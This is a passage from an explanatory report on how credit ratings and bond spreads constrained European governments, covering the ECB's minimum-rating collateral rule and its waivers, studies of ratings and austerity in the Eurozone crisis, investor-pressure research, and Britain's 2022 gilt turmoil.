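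Old debt makes this worse. With a limit of 70% and no old debt, only the good outcome is possible. Old debt worth 5% of output moves the two ratios to 66% and 72%, on either side of the limit, and old debt worth 10% moves both above it. A central bank could therefore introduce such a limit in good times and discover the danger only years later, after a recession had added to the debt. In an extended version of the model, a stricter collateral policy can also make a government default in a recession when it otherwise would not have.

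The example exaggerates how fast this happens because it assumes that all the debt takes on the new interest rate at once and that eligibility is worth ten percentage points. For the government with debt of 120% of GDP, one extra point of interest adds only 0.18 points to the ratio in the first year. The government would have to be very close to the limit for that alone to push it over. The danger is greater if investors and rating committees look several years ahead, or if banks stop buying the bonds altogether.

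### How the European Central Bank came to use ratings

Lengwiler and Orphanides had in mind a rule of the European Central Bank (ECB), which serves all the Eurozone's governments. Most central banks lend against their own government's bonds whatever the rating. The ECB instead takes the best grade that a government has from any of the agencies it recognises, and uses it to decide whether banks can pledge the bonds and how much they can borrow against them. The haircut is the part of a bond's value that the ECB won't lend against, so with a 10% haircut, a bank can borrow €90 against a €100 bond. In 2019, according to Lengwiler and Orphanides, the haircut on a bond with five to seven years to run was 2% at A, 10% at BBB and 100% at BB.

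The jump to 100% is serious because banks tend to hold a lot of their own government's debt. A bank that cannot borrow from the central bank may fail within days, and its government usually has to rescue it while struggling to borrow too.

*The politics of the ECB's market-based approach to government debt* (van 't Klooster, 2023) reconstructs the rule's history from internal documents and interviews with central bankers. In the 1990s, the officials designing the ECB disagreed about whether governments should need a minimum rating. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed the idea and warned of handing part of the ECB's sovereignty to "a few, profit-oriented agencies". Most of the others thought that assessing borrowers themselves would be too much work. In 1997 they agreed on a minimum rating but kept it secret to avoid giving the agencies undue power. No government's rating came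 near it. The ECB published the minimum, A-, in 2005 and lowered it to BBB- in 2008.

Accounts differ on why it went public. Lengwiler and Orphanides think the ECB wanted to restrain government borrowing. European governments had just loosened their shared budget rules, and the ECB had written that the euro was weakening the discipline that markets normally impose. (Orphanides later sat on the ECB's Governing Council, its main decision-making body, as governor of Cyprus's central bank.) But the council's minutes from February 2005 show that it rejected a proposal to tie eligibility to the budget rules. Van 't Klooster thinks officials wanted to avoid judging governments themselves, and that the agencies' grades let them present a political choice as a technical one.

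The minutes are good evidence against a deliberate plan to punish overspending, although some officials may still have welcomed the pressure. If van 't Klooster is right, a score can gain power because officials would rather not make the judgement themselves, even if no one believes the score is especially accurate. An AI-derived score might spare them that judgement at least as well as a rating does.

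### Portugal's one remaining grade

By 2016, Portugal's access to the ECB depended on its rating from DBRS, a Canadian agency with about 2% of the world ratings market. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had all cut Portugal's bonds below investment grade after the country's €78 billion rescue in 2011. Only DBRS had not, according to ECO News' *Portugal keeps access to EU financial help* (2016). It rated Portugal BBB (low), the equivalent of BBB-, so a one-notch cut would have stopped banks from pledging Portuguese bonds to the ECB as collateral. A cut would also have ended the ECB's purchases of those bonds, according to BBVA Research's *Yields rose sharply ahead of today's US GDP figures* (2016).

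Portugal's Socialist government, which relied on the Communists and the Left Bloc, had come to power in November 2015 promising to end austerity. DBRS confirmed the rating in April 2016 and scheduled its next review for 21 October, a week after the 2017 budget was due. Shortly before that, the finance minister, Mário Centeno, had lunch with DBRS in Washington. He said afterwards that the agency felt "very comfortable" about Portugal's public finances, according to the Irish Examiner's *Lisbon's bonds rise on outlook*. The day before the review, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, confirmed that a downgrade would exclude Portugal from the purchases.

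DBRS left the rating unchanged, citing Portugal's membership of the euro and its "adherence to the EU economic governance framework", as Bloomberg's *Portugal Keeps Credit Rating That Ensures Eligibility for QE* (2016) reported. Following the EU's budget rules therefore helped Portugal keep its rating, which gave it access to the ECB.

It is harder to say whether DBRS changed anything the government did. Portugal was subject to the budget rules anyway, and nobody knows what budget it would have written without the review. Orphanides (2022), in *Social Capital and Financial Stability*, blames the ECB's reliance on ratings for an "extremely high penalty on the Portuguese people" through an unwarranted spread. Fear of a downgrade unsettled the bond market that autumn. But Portugal also had weak banks and debt of about 130% of GDP, and Orphanides does not separate their effect on the spread from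 the effect of the ECB's reliance on ratings.

The ECB's practice of using the best available grade also protected Portugal. If it had used the second-best, Portugal would already have failed the test.

### Waivers and their conditions

The ECB had made exceptions before. In July 2011 it stopped applying the minimum rating to Portugal, explaining that the government had agreed an adjustment programme with its lenders and had shown a "strong commitment" to carry it out (ECB, 2011). An adjustment programme is a package of spending cuts, tax changes and other reforms that a government accepts in return for emergency loans. Greece, Ireland and Cyprus obtained waivers on similar terms.

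| Waiver began | Government | Did it depend on an adjustment programme? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 | Greece | Yes |
| March 2011 | Ireland | Yes |
| July 2011 | Portugal | Yes |
| May 2013 | Cyprus | Yes |
| April 2020 | Greece | No |

The condition later became a written rule. The ECB's *Additional temporary measures relating to Eurosystem refinancing operations and eligibility of collateral* (2014) allows the Governing Council to waive the minimum rating for a government in an EU and International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, for as long as the Council considers that the government is complying. Portugal had left its programme in 2014. If DBRS had downgraded it in 2016, the obvious way to regain access would have been to enter another programme, which an anti-austerity government could hardly have done without abandoning its platform. That would have limited the government much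 more than paying a few dozen basis points more in interest.

In February 2015, soon after a left-wing government took office in Greece and began to contest the programme, the ECB withdrew its waiver of the minimum-rating rule for Greek government debt. By the summer, Greeks could take only small sums out of their banks. Van 't Klooster argues that the rating rule led to those restrictions. But Yanis Varoufakis, then finance minister, recalls Draghi saying that the timing hardly mattered because Greek banks had already run out of most eligible collateral. If so, the run on deposits and the ECB's limits on emergency loans probably did more damage than the loss of the waiver.

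Governments could also lose a waiver by finishing a programme. Cyprus lost its waiver in 2016 and Greece in 2018, when the ECB stopped counting them as programme countries, although neither had regained investment grade. *Guideline (EU) 2019/1034 of the European Central Bank* (2019) required an explicit decision for any future waiver.

In April 2020, the ECB granted a waiver that let it accept Greek bonds again, with no new programme in place. Bakker, Bortolussi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradual phasing-out of pandemic collateral easing measures*, explain that the ECB's general rules let the Governing Council depart from ratings when it sees good reason. When the ECB extended the waiver in 2022, it took into account that Greece still faced regular reviews and received EU recovery money that depended on reforms. Some conditions therefore remained, but the ECB had shown that it could grant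 a waiver without a full programme, and that it had chosen to insist on one in earlier years.

### The pandemic suspension

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the gap between Italian and German yields widened by more than a percentage point within days. The ECB announced large bond purchases on 18 March. Spreads narrowed, then widened again in April as investors worried about downgrades. On 22 April the ECB (2020) decided that bonds rated BBB- or better on 7 April would stay eligible as collateral after a downgrade, as long as they did not fall below BB. Haircuts would still depend on the actual rating. The ECB wanted to avoid "procyclical dynamics", in which downgrades caused by a recession make the recession worse.

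Lengwiler and Orphanides credit this decision with averting a crisis. Spreads fell sharply afterwards even though public finances were deteriorating, and they widened again after 24 March 2022, when the ECB (2022) announced that the protection would end. The timing fits their model, but the ECB also bought €901 billion of government debt in 2020, which according to van 't Klooster equalled 92% of the deficits Eurozone governments expected that year. EU leaders were meanwhile negotiating a joint recovery fund. In the spring of 2022 the ECB was winding down its purchases and preparing to raise interest rates, which would have widened spreads anyway. Lengwiler and Orphanides accept that separating these effects is "not straightforward".

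One of their supporting details looks wrong. The spread on two-year Italian bonds reacted later than spreads on longer ones, which they explain by saying that the rating rule would not return until March 2024, so the shorter bonds were safe. But the ECB's announcement ended the protection for downgraded bonds on 8 July 2022. March 2024 was the date for withdrawing other measures, such as the acceptance of certain bank loans.

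Any effect the suspension had on governments came through expectations, because no Eurozone government lost investment grade while it was in force. Bakker and colleagues attribute over 90% of the extra collateral from the pandemic measures to lower haircuts and wider acceptance of loans. The suspension could still have calmed investors by removing their fear of what a downgrade would do, as the models with two outcomes predict. But the evidence is also consistent with the suspension having made no difference to spreads.

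### Does the ECB rely on ratings mechanically?

Christine Lagarde, who succeeded Draghi in 2019, told ten members of the European Parliament in a letter that the ECB does not "mechanically rely" on the agencies, because it examines the reasons behind every rating it uses for Eurozone governments (Lagarde, 2025). As evidence, she cited the waivers for Greece, Portugal and Cyprus. She added that the Governing Council reserves the right to depart from ratings again.

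The ECB can indeed make a separate judgement whenever it wants to, but unless it makes an exception, a government that loses its last investment-grade rating loses eligibility. The three waivers that Lagarde cites all came with adjustment programmes. The letter gives no example of the ECB using its own analysis to overrule a rating in ordinary times, and in 2016 Draghi told investors that a downgrade would count.

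Investors who can't predict whether the ECB will make an exception also have reason to sell before they find out. *Government bonds in the ECB collateral framework* (Orphanides, 2023) quotes a June 2022 parliamentary hearing in which Lagarde was asked whether predictability was better than discretion in a central bank. She answered that the framework was "work in progress" and that the ECB could depart from it if necessary. Leaving that decision with people has some value, but it does little for a government that has to sell bonds next week.

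The rule remained in place in 2026, so a Eurozone government whose best rating falls to BB+ still needs the Governing Council to make an exception. The ECB (2025) decided to use the second-best rating for private assets such as bank bonds, but it kept the best rating for Eurozone governments. Since 2023 it has also recognised Scope Ratings, so one more agency's rating could keep a government's bonds eligible. In January 2026 the ECB (2026) deleted several articles of its 2014 guideline but kept the waiver for programme countries. In June the ECB (2026) announced the last step in ending its crisis-era measures, which concerned loans to companies and did not affect government bonds.

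## Did ratings and spreads force austerity in the Eurozone crisis?

High borrowing costs pushed several Eurozone governments to reduce their deficits faster than they would have chosen, through spending cuts and tax rises. It is much less clear how much of the pressure for this austerity came from credit ratings, or whether investors were panicking or responding to real weakness.

### The crisis in outline

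The financial crash of 2008 left many governments with large deficits and failing banks. Britain and the United States had debts as large as much of the Eurozone's but kept borrowing cheaply. In *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, De Grauwe and Ji (2013) attribute the difference to currency. If the British government runs short of cash, the Bank of England can create pounds to lend it, so bondholders know they will get their pounds back. Eurozone governments owe euros, which they cannot create, and in 2010 the ECB had made no promise to lend them any.

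| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2009 | Greece's new government says the deficit will exceed 12% of GDP, far above earlier figures |
| May 2010 | Eurozone governments and the IMF agree to rescue Greece |
| November 2010 | Ireland asks for a rescue |
| April 2011 | Portugal asks for a rescue |
| November 2011 | Silvio Berlusconi resigns as Italy's prime minister |
| March 2012 | Greece makes private bondholders accept large losses |
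| July to September 2012 | The ECB promises to support governments' bonds |
| July 2015 | Greek voters reject their lenders' terms, and the government accepts similar ones eight days later |

### Italy, November 2011

Italy never took a rescue loan, so it comes closest to showing what a spread can do by itself, although the ECB was involved there too. In August 2011 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his chosen successor, Mario Draghi, wrote privately to Berlusconi to ask for a balanced budget by 2013, pension changes and looser employment law. The ECB began buying Italian bonds three days later.

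The purchases did not calm investors for long. On 8 November a budget vote showed that Berlusconi had lost his majority. The next day Italy's ten-year yield passed 7%, a level investors associated with the earlier rescues. LCH.Clearnet, a clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers, also demanded larger deposits against Italian bonds. Berlusconi resigned on 12 November. Four days later Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, took office with no party politicians in his cabinet. By Christmas, parliament had raised the pension age and restored a property tax on family homes.

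Berlusconi might have lost office anyway, because his coalition was breaking up, he was on trial, and he had quarrelled with his finance minister. But the bond yield made the matter urgent and helps explain why parties that could have demanded an election voted for an unelected prime minister instead.

Ratings are a weaker explanation. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had all downgraded Italy that autumn, but each still rated it at least four notches above BBB-, well above the level at which many funds are forced to sell. The change of government did not satisfy investors, and Italy's yield was above 7% again before the end of November.

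### Greece, July 2015

The left-wing party Syriza won the Greek election of January 2015 on a promise to end austerity. By then Greece owed most of its debt to other Eurozone governments, the ECB and the IMF. It hardly borrowed from private investors, so a wider spread cost it little.

After five months of failed talks, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. Greeks were already withdrawing their savings, and on 28 June the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency loans to Greek banks. The government closed the banks the next day and limited withdrawals from cash machines to €60 a day. On 30 June it missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. On 13 July Tsipras agreed to a third rescue, worth up to €86 billion, in return for higher sales taxes, pension cuts and a fund to sell state assets. His party, Syriza, split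 over the deal, but he won a new election in September.

Tsipras could legally have refused the bailout terms. The banks would then have stayed shut, and Greece would probably have had to issue its own currency, although polls suggested that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. Refusing would therefore have harmed Greece far more than any rise in interest payments.

Greece's experience in 2015 is good evidence that a government can keep its legal powers and still have almost no discretion. But official lenders and frightened depositors applied the pressure that year, so the case is weak evidence about ratings or spreads. Private investors mattered mainly because they had stopped lending in 2010, which left Greece dependent on official lenders.

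### Did higher spreads mean deeper cuts?

In February 2013 De Grauwe and Ji published an article on VoxEU, a website for economic research, that plotted countries' average spreads in 2011 against the austerity measures they introduced that year. The points lay almost on a straight line, and differences in spreads accounted for 97% of the differences in austerity. Greece had the highest spread and announced measures worth more than 10% of GDP, while Germany, whose spread is zero by definition, announced none.

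The comparison covered only six countries: Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Germany. A reply published by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, objected to that choice of sample. With so few countries, an extreme case such as Greece can account for much of a close fit. Greece also had a deficit of about 15% of GDP in 2009, and a government with a deficit that large has to cut more than Germany does, whatever interest rate investors charge.

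Greece, Ireland and Portugal had the highest spreads, and they were also the three countries whose rescue programmes required cuts as a condition of their loans. The line on the chart would therefore look much the same whether investors had frightened these governments into cutting or officials had written the cuts into loan agreements.

De Grauwe and Ji count the programmes as part of market pressure, because panic left these governments to beg "cap in hand" from creditor countries. That is a fair account of why they needed the loans, but negotiators from the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF set the pace of the cuts, and they could have lent more and asked for slower cuts. Much of the discretion that Greek, Irish and Portuguese ministers lost passed to these officials.

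De Grauwe and Ji accepted that their first sample was small. In *Has the Eurozone Become Less Fragile?* (2015), they repeated the test with 19 countries, eight of them outside the euro, from 2000 to 2014. They measured austerity as the yearly improvement in a government's budget, excluding interest payments and the effects of booms and recessions. They compared each year's austerity with the previous year's spread, so that the cuts could not have caused the spread.

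In the simplest equation, each extra percentage point of spread was associated with extra austerity of 0.25% of GDP. In the preferred equation the figure was 0.62%, which implies about 2.5% of GDP in extra cuts and tax rises when spreads widened by four points. The equations accounted for only 13% to 23% of the variation in austerity, far below 97%. Spreads still seem to matter, but most of the differences between countries and years had other causes.

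The preferred figure also depends on a questionable assumption. Something other than spreads might have driven austerity, so De Grauwe and Ji used only the part of the spread predicted by three things: the spread a year earlier, whether the year fell between 2009 and 2014, and the ECB's 2012 promise. This assumes that none of the three affected austerity except through spreads. But between 2009 and 2014 governments also faced huge deficits and stricter EU budget rules, which gave them reasons to cut even if their spreads had not moved.

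For a given rise in the spread, governments inside and outside the euro tightened their budgets by similar amounts, but spreads moved much further inside the euro. This complicates the idea that euro membership made governments more responsive to market pressure.

De Grauwe and Ji also looked at automatic stabilisers, the falls in tax receipts and rises in benefit payments that happen in a recession without anyone deciding on them. Before the crisis, a 1% fall in Eurozone output raised the debt ratio by 0.52% in the next quarter. Afterwards it raised the ratio by only about 0.20%, which they take as a sign that panic had forced governments to cancel out the stabilisers. In EU countries outside the euro, the figure was 0.21% before the crisis and did not change significantly, so the Eurozone ended up at about the same level as them.

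The VoxEU article also reports that the countries that cut most had the deepest recessions in 2011 and 2012 and the largest rises in their debt ratios, as one would expect when growth falls while debt is already high. It adds that the market pressure was one-sided, because bond investors penalised Greece and Spain for borrowing but did not push Germany to spend more. De Grauwe and Ji calculated that Germany could have run a deficit of nearly 3% of GDP without raising its debt ratio.

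### What the ECB's promise changed

In July 2012 Draghi, by then president of the ECB, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. On 6 September the ECB announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of a troubled government's bonds if necessary. Draghi's justification, quoted in De Grauwe's *From panic-driven austerity to symmetric macroeconomic policies in the eurozone* (2013), was that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium" of self-fulfilling expectations. This is the danger in Calvo's model, where frightened lenders ask for so much interest that the government cannot pay.

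Spreads fell steeply even though the ECB bought no bonds under the programme. De Grauwe and Ji found in their VoxEU article that differences in countries' spreads in mid-2012 accounted for 97% of the variation in how far those spreads had fallen by early 2013. Greece had the highest initial spread and the largest fall, Portugal came second in both, and the rest followed in order. Debt ratios rose in every country over the same months. De Grauwe and Ji conclude that fear had driven spreads up and that the ECB had removed that fear.

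The debt ratios are better evidence for this than the 97%. Suppose three countries have spreads of 20, 10 and 2 percentage points, and the ECB's promise halves each one's chance of default. Their spreads will fall by about 10, 5 and 1 points. The starting spread would explain all the variation in the falls even if investors had judged the original risks perfectly, so a close fit cannot show that the earlier spreads were too high. Greece, again the extreme case, also got direct help in November 2012, when its official lenders reduced its interest payments and postponed repayments.

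The episode shows that borrowing costs depended heavily on what investors expected the ECB to do. Governments had not suddenly become thriftier in August 2012, yet they could soon borrow much more cheaply. But the promise still left pressure for austerity, because a government would have had to accept an austerity programme to qualify for the purchases.

De Grauwe and Ji's *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* tries to measure investors' fear more directly by comparing ten Eurozone countries with 14 rich countries that issue their own currencies, from 2000 to 2011. Before the crisis, debt made almost no difference to spreads in either group. After 2008, an extra ten percentage points of debt went with spreads 1.2 points higher in the Eurozone, but only a quarter of a point higher in the other countries.

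De Grauwe and Ji divided the rise in each country's spread between its economic fundamentals, such as debt and growth, and movements shared by all the countries' spreads. Fundamentals explained about 60% of the rise in Greece, about half in Portugal and Ireland, and little of it in Spain. They attribute the shared movements to market sentiment.

Some of the common movement in spreads probably reflected well-founded worry. It became strong at the end of 2010, after the leaders of Germany and France agreed in October that private bondholders should share the losses in future rescues. That was bad news for anyone holding a weak government's bonds. A real chance that the euro would break up would also have moved many spreads together. The study's fundamentals also left out the losses hidden in Spanish and Irish banks. Its division of spreads into fundamentals and common movement is useful mainly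 as a warning that a spread of five percentage points does not measure how badly a government has managed its budget.

### Were the downgrades harsher than the economy justified?

Agencies could have made a panic worse by downgrading countries more than their finances warranted. *PIGS or Lambs?* (Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung, 2011) tested this with Fitch's ratings of 26 OECD countries from 1999 to 2010. They estimated how Fitch's ratings normally depended on income, growth, debt, deficits, inflation and past bond yields, and checked whether Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain were rated lower than this pattern predicted.

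In 2009 and 2010, but not before, countries in the group were rated on average 2.3 notches lower than a country outside it with the same figures. Allowing for permanent differences between countries reduced the gap to 1.3 notches, which was still statistically significant.

Gärtner and colleagues say that their result needs a "pinch of salt", because it depends on how well their equation describes what Fitch does. They call the unexplained part of a rating "arbitrary", but it includes anything that Fitch knew and the equation left out, such as the Irish banks' future losses. Later events are awkward for them too. Fitch still rated Greece BBB- at the end of 2010, and Greece defaulted 15 months later. If Fitch had followed the equation more closely, it would have given Greece an even better grade. (One could answer that the downgrades helped to cause the default, but Greece's debts were very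 large on any account.)

Gärtner and colleagues also report that investors charged more for the unexplained part of a rating. Each notch of the special markdown for the four countries was associated with a spread 1.35 percentage points higher, or about three points for the whole 2.3 notches. But the markdown in their equation is the same number for all four countries in both years, and zero for every other country. Its estimated effect is therefore just the extra spread that the four countries had in 2009 and 2010, whatever the reason, and would have been about three points even if every investor had ignored Fitch.

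Another of their estimates, which covers the other countries and years, is more informative. Ratings there also differed from the equation's predictions, and each notch of difference was associated with a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point in spreads. This is some evidence that investors paid attention to Fitch's judgement, though they may simply have noticed the same things as Fitch.

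The researchers ran a Granger causality test on weekly data for the four countries to find out whether ratings or spreads moved first. The test checks whether past changes in ratings help to predict spreads better than past spreads do alone, and then checks the reverse. They report that they could never reject the idea that ratings caused spreads, but could reject the reverse in two of the four cases. As worded, this result is weak support for the claim that ratings drove spreads. A Granger test normally assumes no influence and looks for evidence against that assumption, so failing to reject an influence proves very little. Even a clear result would show only that ratings changed before spreads did, which would not establish that ratings caused the change.

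### Did downgrades and spreads feed each other?

Another problem with the Granger test is that ratings stay unchanged for months and then jump, while spreads move every day. Url (2012), in *Rating Agencies*, a study for the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, argues that this makes the test unreliable. He instead treated each rating change as a separate event, comparing spreads before and after 94 changes by S&P, Moody's and Fitch for Greece, Ireland, Spain and Portugal between December 1994 and July 2011.

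Ratings and spreads influenced each other. If a country's spread had widened by one percentage point since an agency's last rating change, the next change was on average 1.3 notches lower. A one-notch downgrade then widened the spread by about 0.2 points within a month and up to 0.5 points within three months. Url concludes that these effects are too small to create a vicious circle and that the agencies reacted to events more than they caused them.

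Downgrades could have made the crisis considerably worse without starting an endless spiral, as a short calculation shows. Suppose bad news widens a spread by one percentage point and the agencies respond with a downgrade of 1.3 notches. If each notch adds 0.5 points, the downgrade widens the spread by another 0.65 points. That prompts a further downgrade of about 0.85 notches, which adds another 0.42 points. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process stops, but by then the spread has widened by almost three points instead of one. If each notch adds only 0.2 points, the one-month figure, the total is about 1.35 points.

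The true figure could be higher or lower than this. Url studied only occasions when an agency changed a rating. This leaves out weeks when spreads widened and no agency reacted, which makes the agencies look more responsive than they were. On the other hand, he made separate allowances for four cases that fitted his equations badly. In two of them, the spread rose by over five percentage points more than predicted in the three months after a rating change. Making these allowances is reasonable for estimating a typical effect, but if vicious circles are rare and severe, these cases are the ones most worth checking. His data also end before Italy's crisis.

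Url found that agencies also follow one another. An agency whose rating was above the average of the other two tended to lower it. Three downgrades in a month may therefore reflect one new judgement and two agencies catching up, although an investor could easily take them for three independent opinions. De Grauwe and Ji left ratings out of their equations for spreads because agencies react to spreads. They worried that ratings, if included, would seem to explain the crisis when they were partly a reaction to it.

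### The 50 basis points in the Lisbon study

A University of Lisbon working paper, *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union*, covers a much longer period, with ratings of all 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024. Afonso, Alves and colleagues (2026) used eight figures, including debt, inflation and government revenue, to predict what rating each country should have had in each year, which they call the shadow rating. The agency deviation is the actual rating minus the shadow rating, so it is negative for a country that the agencies treated harshly.

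They then compared both parts with the spreads of 19 Eurozone countries. A shadow rating one notch better was associated with a spread about 51 basis points narrower, and one notch of more generous treatment by the agencies with a spread about 52 basis points narrower. Investors seemed to care as much about the agencies' departures from the figures as about the figures.

Afonso and colleagues also used machine learning to predict the ratings, but the 50 basis points come from an ordered probit, a conventional statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked grades. The machine-learning method, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It reproduced the average rating with a typical error of about a tenth of a notch, which left almost no deviation to study. Using its predictions, they found that one notch of deviation was associated with 46 basis points, but the margin of error was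 so wide that the true effect could have been zero.

XGBoost's close fit seems to undermine the idea that the deviations from the conventional model reflect the agencies' judgement, although Afonso and colleagues argue that the fit confirms this. If eight economic figures are enough to predict a rating to within a tenth of a notch, most of those deviations also follow from the figures, in a more complicated way than the conventional model allows. Agencies might, for example, penalise debt more when revenue is low.

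XGBoost may also have partly memorised the data. Debt and revenue change slowly, so a flexible program can identify Portugal in 2013 from its figures and reproduce its grade without learning any general rule. The researchers say they tested the models on years held back from training, but such a close fit is still surprising. A combined model that included XGBoost did noticeably worse than XGBoost alone, with errors of nearly one notch. If XGBoost did memorise the ratings, its fit cannot show whether the conventional model measured judgement correctly.

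The shadow rating also leaves out the quality of a country's institutions, the factor with the most weight in Fitch's model. If a country's courts get worse and Fitch lowers the country's rating in line with its published formula, the study counts this as a departure from fundamentals. The comparison with spreads accounts for permanent differences between countries, but not for changes in institutional quality.

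Some of the other results are more robust. When the researchers used the previous year's deviation and economic conditions, a one-notch deviation was still associated with a 31-basis-point difference in spreads, which reduces the worry that ratings and spreads were both reacting to the same year's news. The association was also larger in countries with debt above 100% of GDP, at 64 basis points a notch compared with 44 elsewhere. This fits the theory that investors watch each other most closely when a government's finances are already fragile. For 2008 to 2013, however, the study found no clear sign that deviations mattered more than usual. Afonso and colleagues describe all these figures as associations and do not claim that the ratings caused the spreads.

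### What made governments cut

Some officials denied that markets had forced austerity. Mainly Macro's *When incomplete ideas get embodied in institutions and the people in them* (2013), a blog post critical of austerity, quotes the European Commission economists Marco Buti and Nicolas Carnot, who wrote that governments had to make large adjustments "not because of the arbitrary will of the markets or of EU institutions" but to make their finances sustainable. De Grauwe and Ji agree that southern countries needed austerity at some point, but they object that panic decided how fast and how hard governments cut. The disagreement is mostly about pace, and it is difficult to settle because nobody can observe what Greece or Spain would have done with cheap loans.

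Austerity also extended well beyond the countries with high spreads. Eurozone governments deliberately tightened their budgets by a combined 4% of the Eurozone's GDP between 2010 and 2014, according to another article on VoxEU. Greece, Ireland and Portugal made up only about 6% of the Eurozone's economy, so even cuts worth 15% of their GDP would have contributed less than one of those four percentage points. The Dutch government, which could borrow almost as cheaply as Germany, made cuts to meet the EU's deficit limit. Budget rules and politicians' own beliefs must account for much of the austerity outside the countries in crisis.

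Excessive downgrades probably contributed even less. If the agencies rated the four countries 2.3 notches too low, and each notch added 50 basis points to their spreads, the harsh ratings added 1.15 percentage points. At De Grauwe and Ji's rate of 0.62% of GDP for each point, that would have led to extra austerity of about 0.7% of GDP a year. This is a small fraction of Greece's austerity in 2011, even though the calculation treats every association as a cause. The calculation could miss a sudden jump when a country lost investment grade, because it relies on averages.

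The order of events suggests that no such jump started the rescues. Greece asked for a rescue on 23 April 2010, four days before S&P became the first agency to cut it below investment grade. Ireland and Portugal also had investment-grade ratings from all three agencies when they asked for help. Investors may have feared the next downgrade, especially in Portugal, which S&P and Fitch had just cut to BBB-. But the rules that force funds to sell did not yet apply, and these governments were already losing the ability to borrow at a rate they could afford.

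That loss of affordable credit is the best-established cause of the harshest austerity. It left Greece, Ireland and Portugal dependent on official lenders, who made cuts a condition of their loans. In Italy the spread hastened a change of government and the cuts that followed, though the ECB had already asked for many of those cuts. Ratings probably added to the pressure in all these countries, but no study has separated their effect from the effect of the bad news that agencies and investors were both responding to.

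## How much freedom do governments keep when markets disapprove?

Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost access to affordable credit while their debt was in a currency they could not create. Most governments outside the Eurozone borrow at least partly in their own currency, and political economists disagree about how much choice investors leave them.

Thomas Friedman, the columnist who ranked Moody's as a superpower, thought markets left governments very little freedom. In *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), he described a "golden straitjacket", a set of policies that any country open to foreign capital has to adopt. It includes a balanced budget, low inflation, a smaller state, lower tariffs, privatisation and the free movement of money across borders. If a government refuses, investors sell its bonds and currency. Friedman believed that when a country adopts these policies, "your economy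 grows and your politics shrinks" (quoted in *The Golden Straitjacket*, Kenen's review of the book). If Friedman was right, investors should react to privatisations, labour laws and changes of government as well as to deficits.

### What investors told Layna Mosley

The political scientist Layna Mosley asked investors what they reacted to. In *Reflections*, Mosley (2019) recalls writing to investment firms in 1997 and spending six months in Europe, mostly in London and Frankfurt, interviewing those who replied. She did more interviews in autumn 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, which let her ask more about emerging markets. Her statistical analysis across countries and years agreed fairly well with the interviews.

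Mosley published the results in an article in 2000 and a book in 2003. When investors judged rich countries, they watched a few indicators, above all inflation and the government's deficit, and reacted strongly if these got worse. They paid little attention to the policies behind them. A government could run a large welfare state or a small one, and tax companies or consumers, as long as the deficit stayed low. Mosley called this pressure strong but narrow.

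Her explanation is that investors study a country only where it is worth their time. Hardly anyone in 1997 expected Sweden to default, so holders of Swedish bonds worried mainly that inflation would erode the value of the repayments. They could judge that risk quickly from the deficit and the inflation rate. In emerging markets default was a real possibility, so investors also wanted to know about elections, labour rules and what the government spent its money on, which made the pressure there both strong and broad.

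A country can move from one group to the other. Investors considered Greece a safe borrower when Mosley's book came out, but not seven years later. Her distinction therefore works better if it is based on whether investors think a government might default, whatever the country's income.

Interviews have limits, since investors may describe themselves as more methodical than they are. Mosley says she would now report more about how she found her interviewees and who declined to meet her.

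### Do bond prices follow anything else?

In *Moving markets?* (2020), Mosley and two co-authors tested the narrow half of her theory with daily data from 37 countries between 2004 and 2012. Government borrowing costs showed little systematic reaction to the 47 most significant reforms of company tax and labour law. This is evidence against the idea that investors compel governments to loosen labour law or cut company tax.

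However, the test covers only reforms that governments went ahead with. If a finance minister drops a plan because officials warn that bondholders will hate it, there is no reaction to measure. Investors could therefore greatly influence labour law even if yields never moved on the day of a reform. They may also have reacted months earlier, when a reform first looked likely.

In *Daily Judgement*, Breen, McMenamin and colleagues found that investors follow more than Mosley's totals. They hand-coded 3,901 paragraphs from the Financial Times and trained a program to sort millions more, covering news about Britain from 1986 to 2012. Some paragraphs were about economic policy and others about the contest for power, such as leadership fights and election strategy. Bond prices were correlated with the amount of news about the contest for power but, in general, not with the amount about economic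 policy.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An investor who cares only about future deficits still has reason to follow a leadership contest, because the winner will write the next budget. Breen and colleagues also measured the amount of political news, not which party it favoured, so their result doesn't show that investors prefer one side.

Breen and McMenamin (2011), in *Political Institutions, Credible Commitment, and Sovereign Debt in Advanced Economies*, compared long-term interest rates in 23 rich countries from 1970 to 2009. Governments paid lower rates where parties shared power and where the parties' views were not far apart. They argue that when a government promises to reduce its deficit and investors accept lower interest in return, the government is then tempted to spend the savings. Coalition partners make it harder to break the promise, and a successor with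 similar views is more likely to keep it. This account explained interest rates much better than the idea that investors prefer right-wing governments.

Rating agencies, by contrast, tend to give lower ratings to countries whose institutions require consensus. If both results are right, agencies have been penalising an arrangement that bondholders rewarded.

### Britain in 2022 and 2026

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, to be funded by borrowing. Inflation was close to 10%. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, had offered to produce an updated forecast, but Kwarteng went ahead without one.

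The ten-year yield rose from about 3.5% the day before the announcement to about 4.5% on 27 September, and the thirty-year yield briefly passed 5%. Pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse. Many had borrowed against British government bonds, known as gilts, and when prices fell they needed cash quickly, so they sold gilts. Bank of England staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half the fall in prices. On 28 September the Bank began buying long-dated gilts, and the thirty-year yield dropped by about a percentage point in a day.

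The Bank also announced that its purchases would end on 14 October. That day Truss dismissed Kwarteng, and three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. By the end of the month the ten-year yield was back at about 3.5%.

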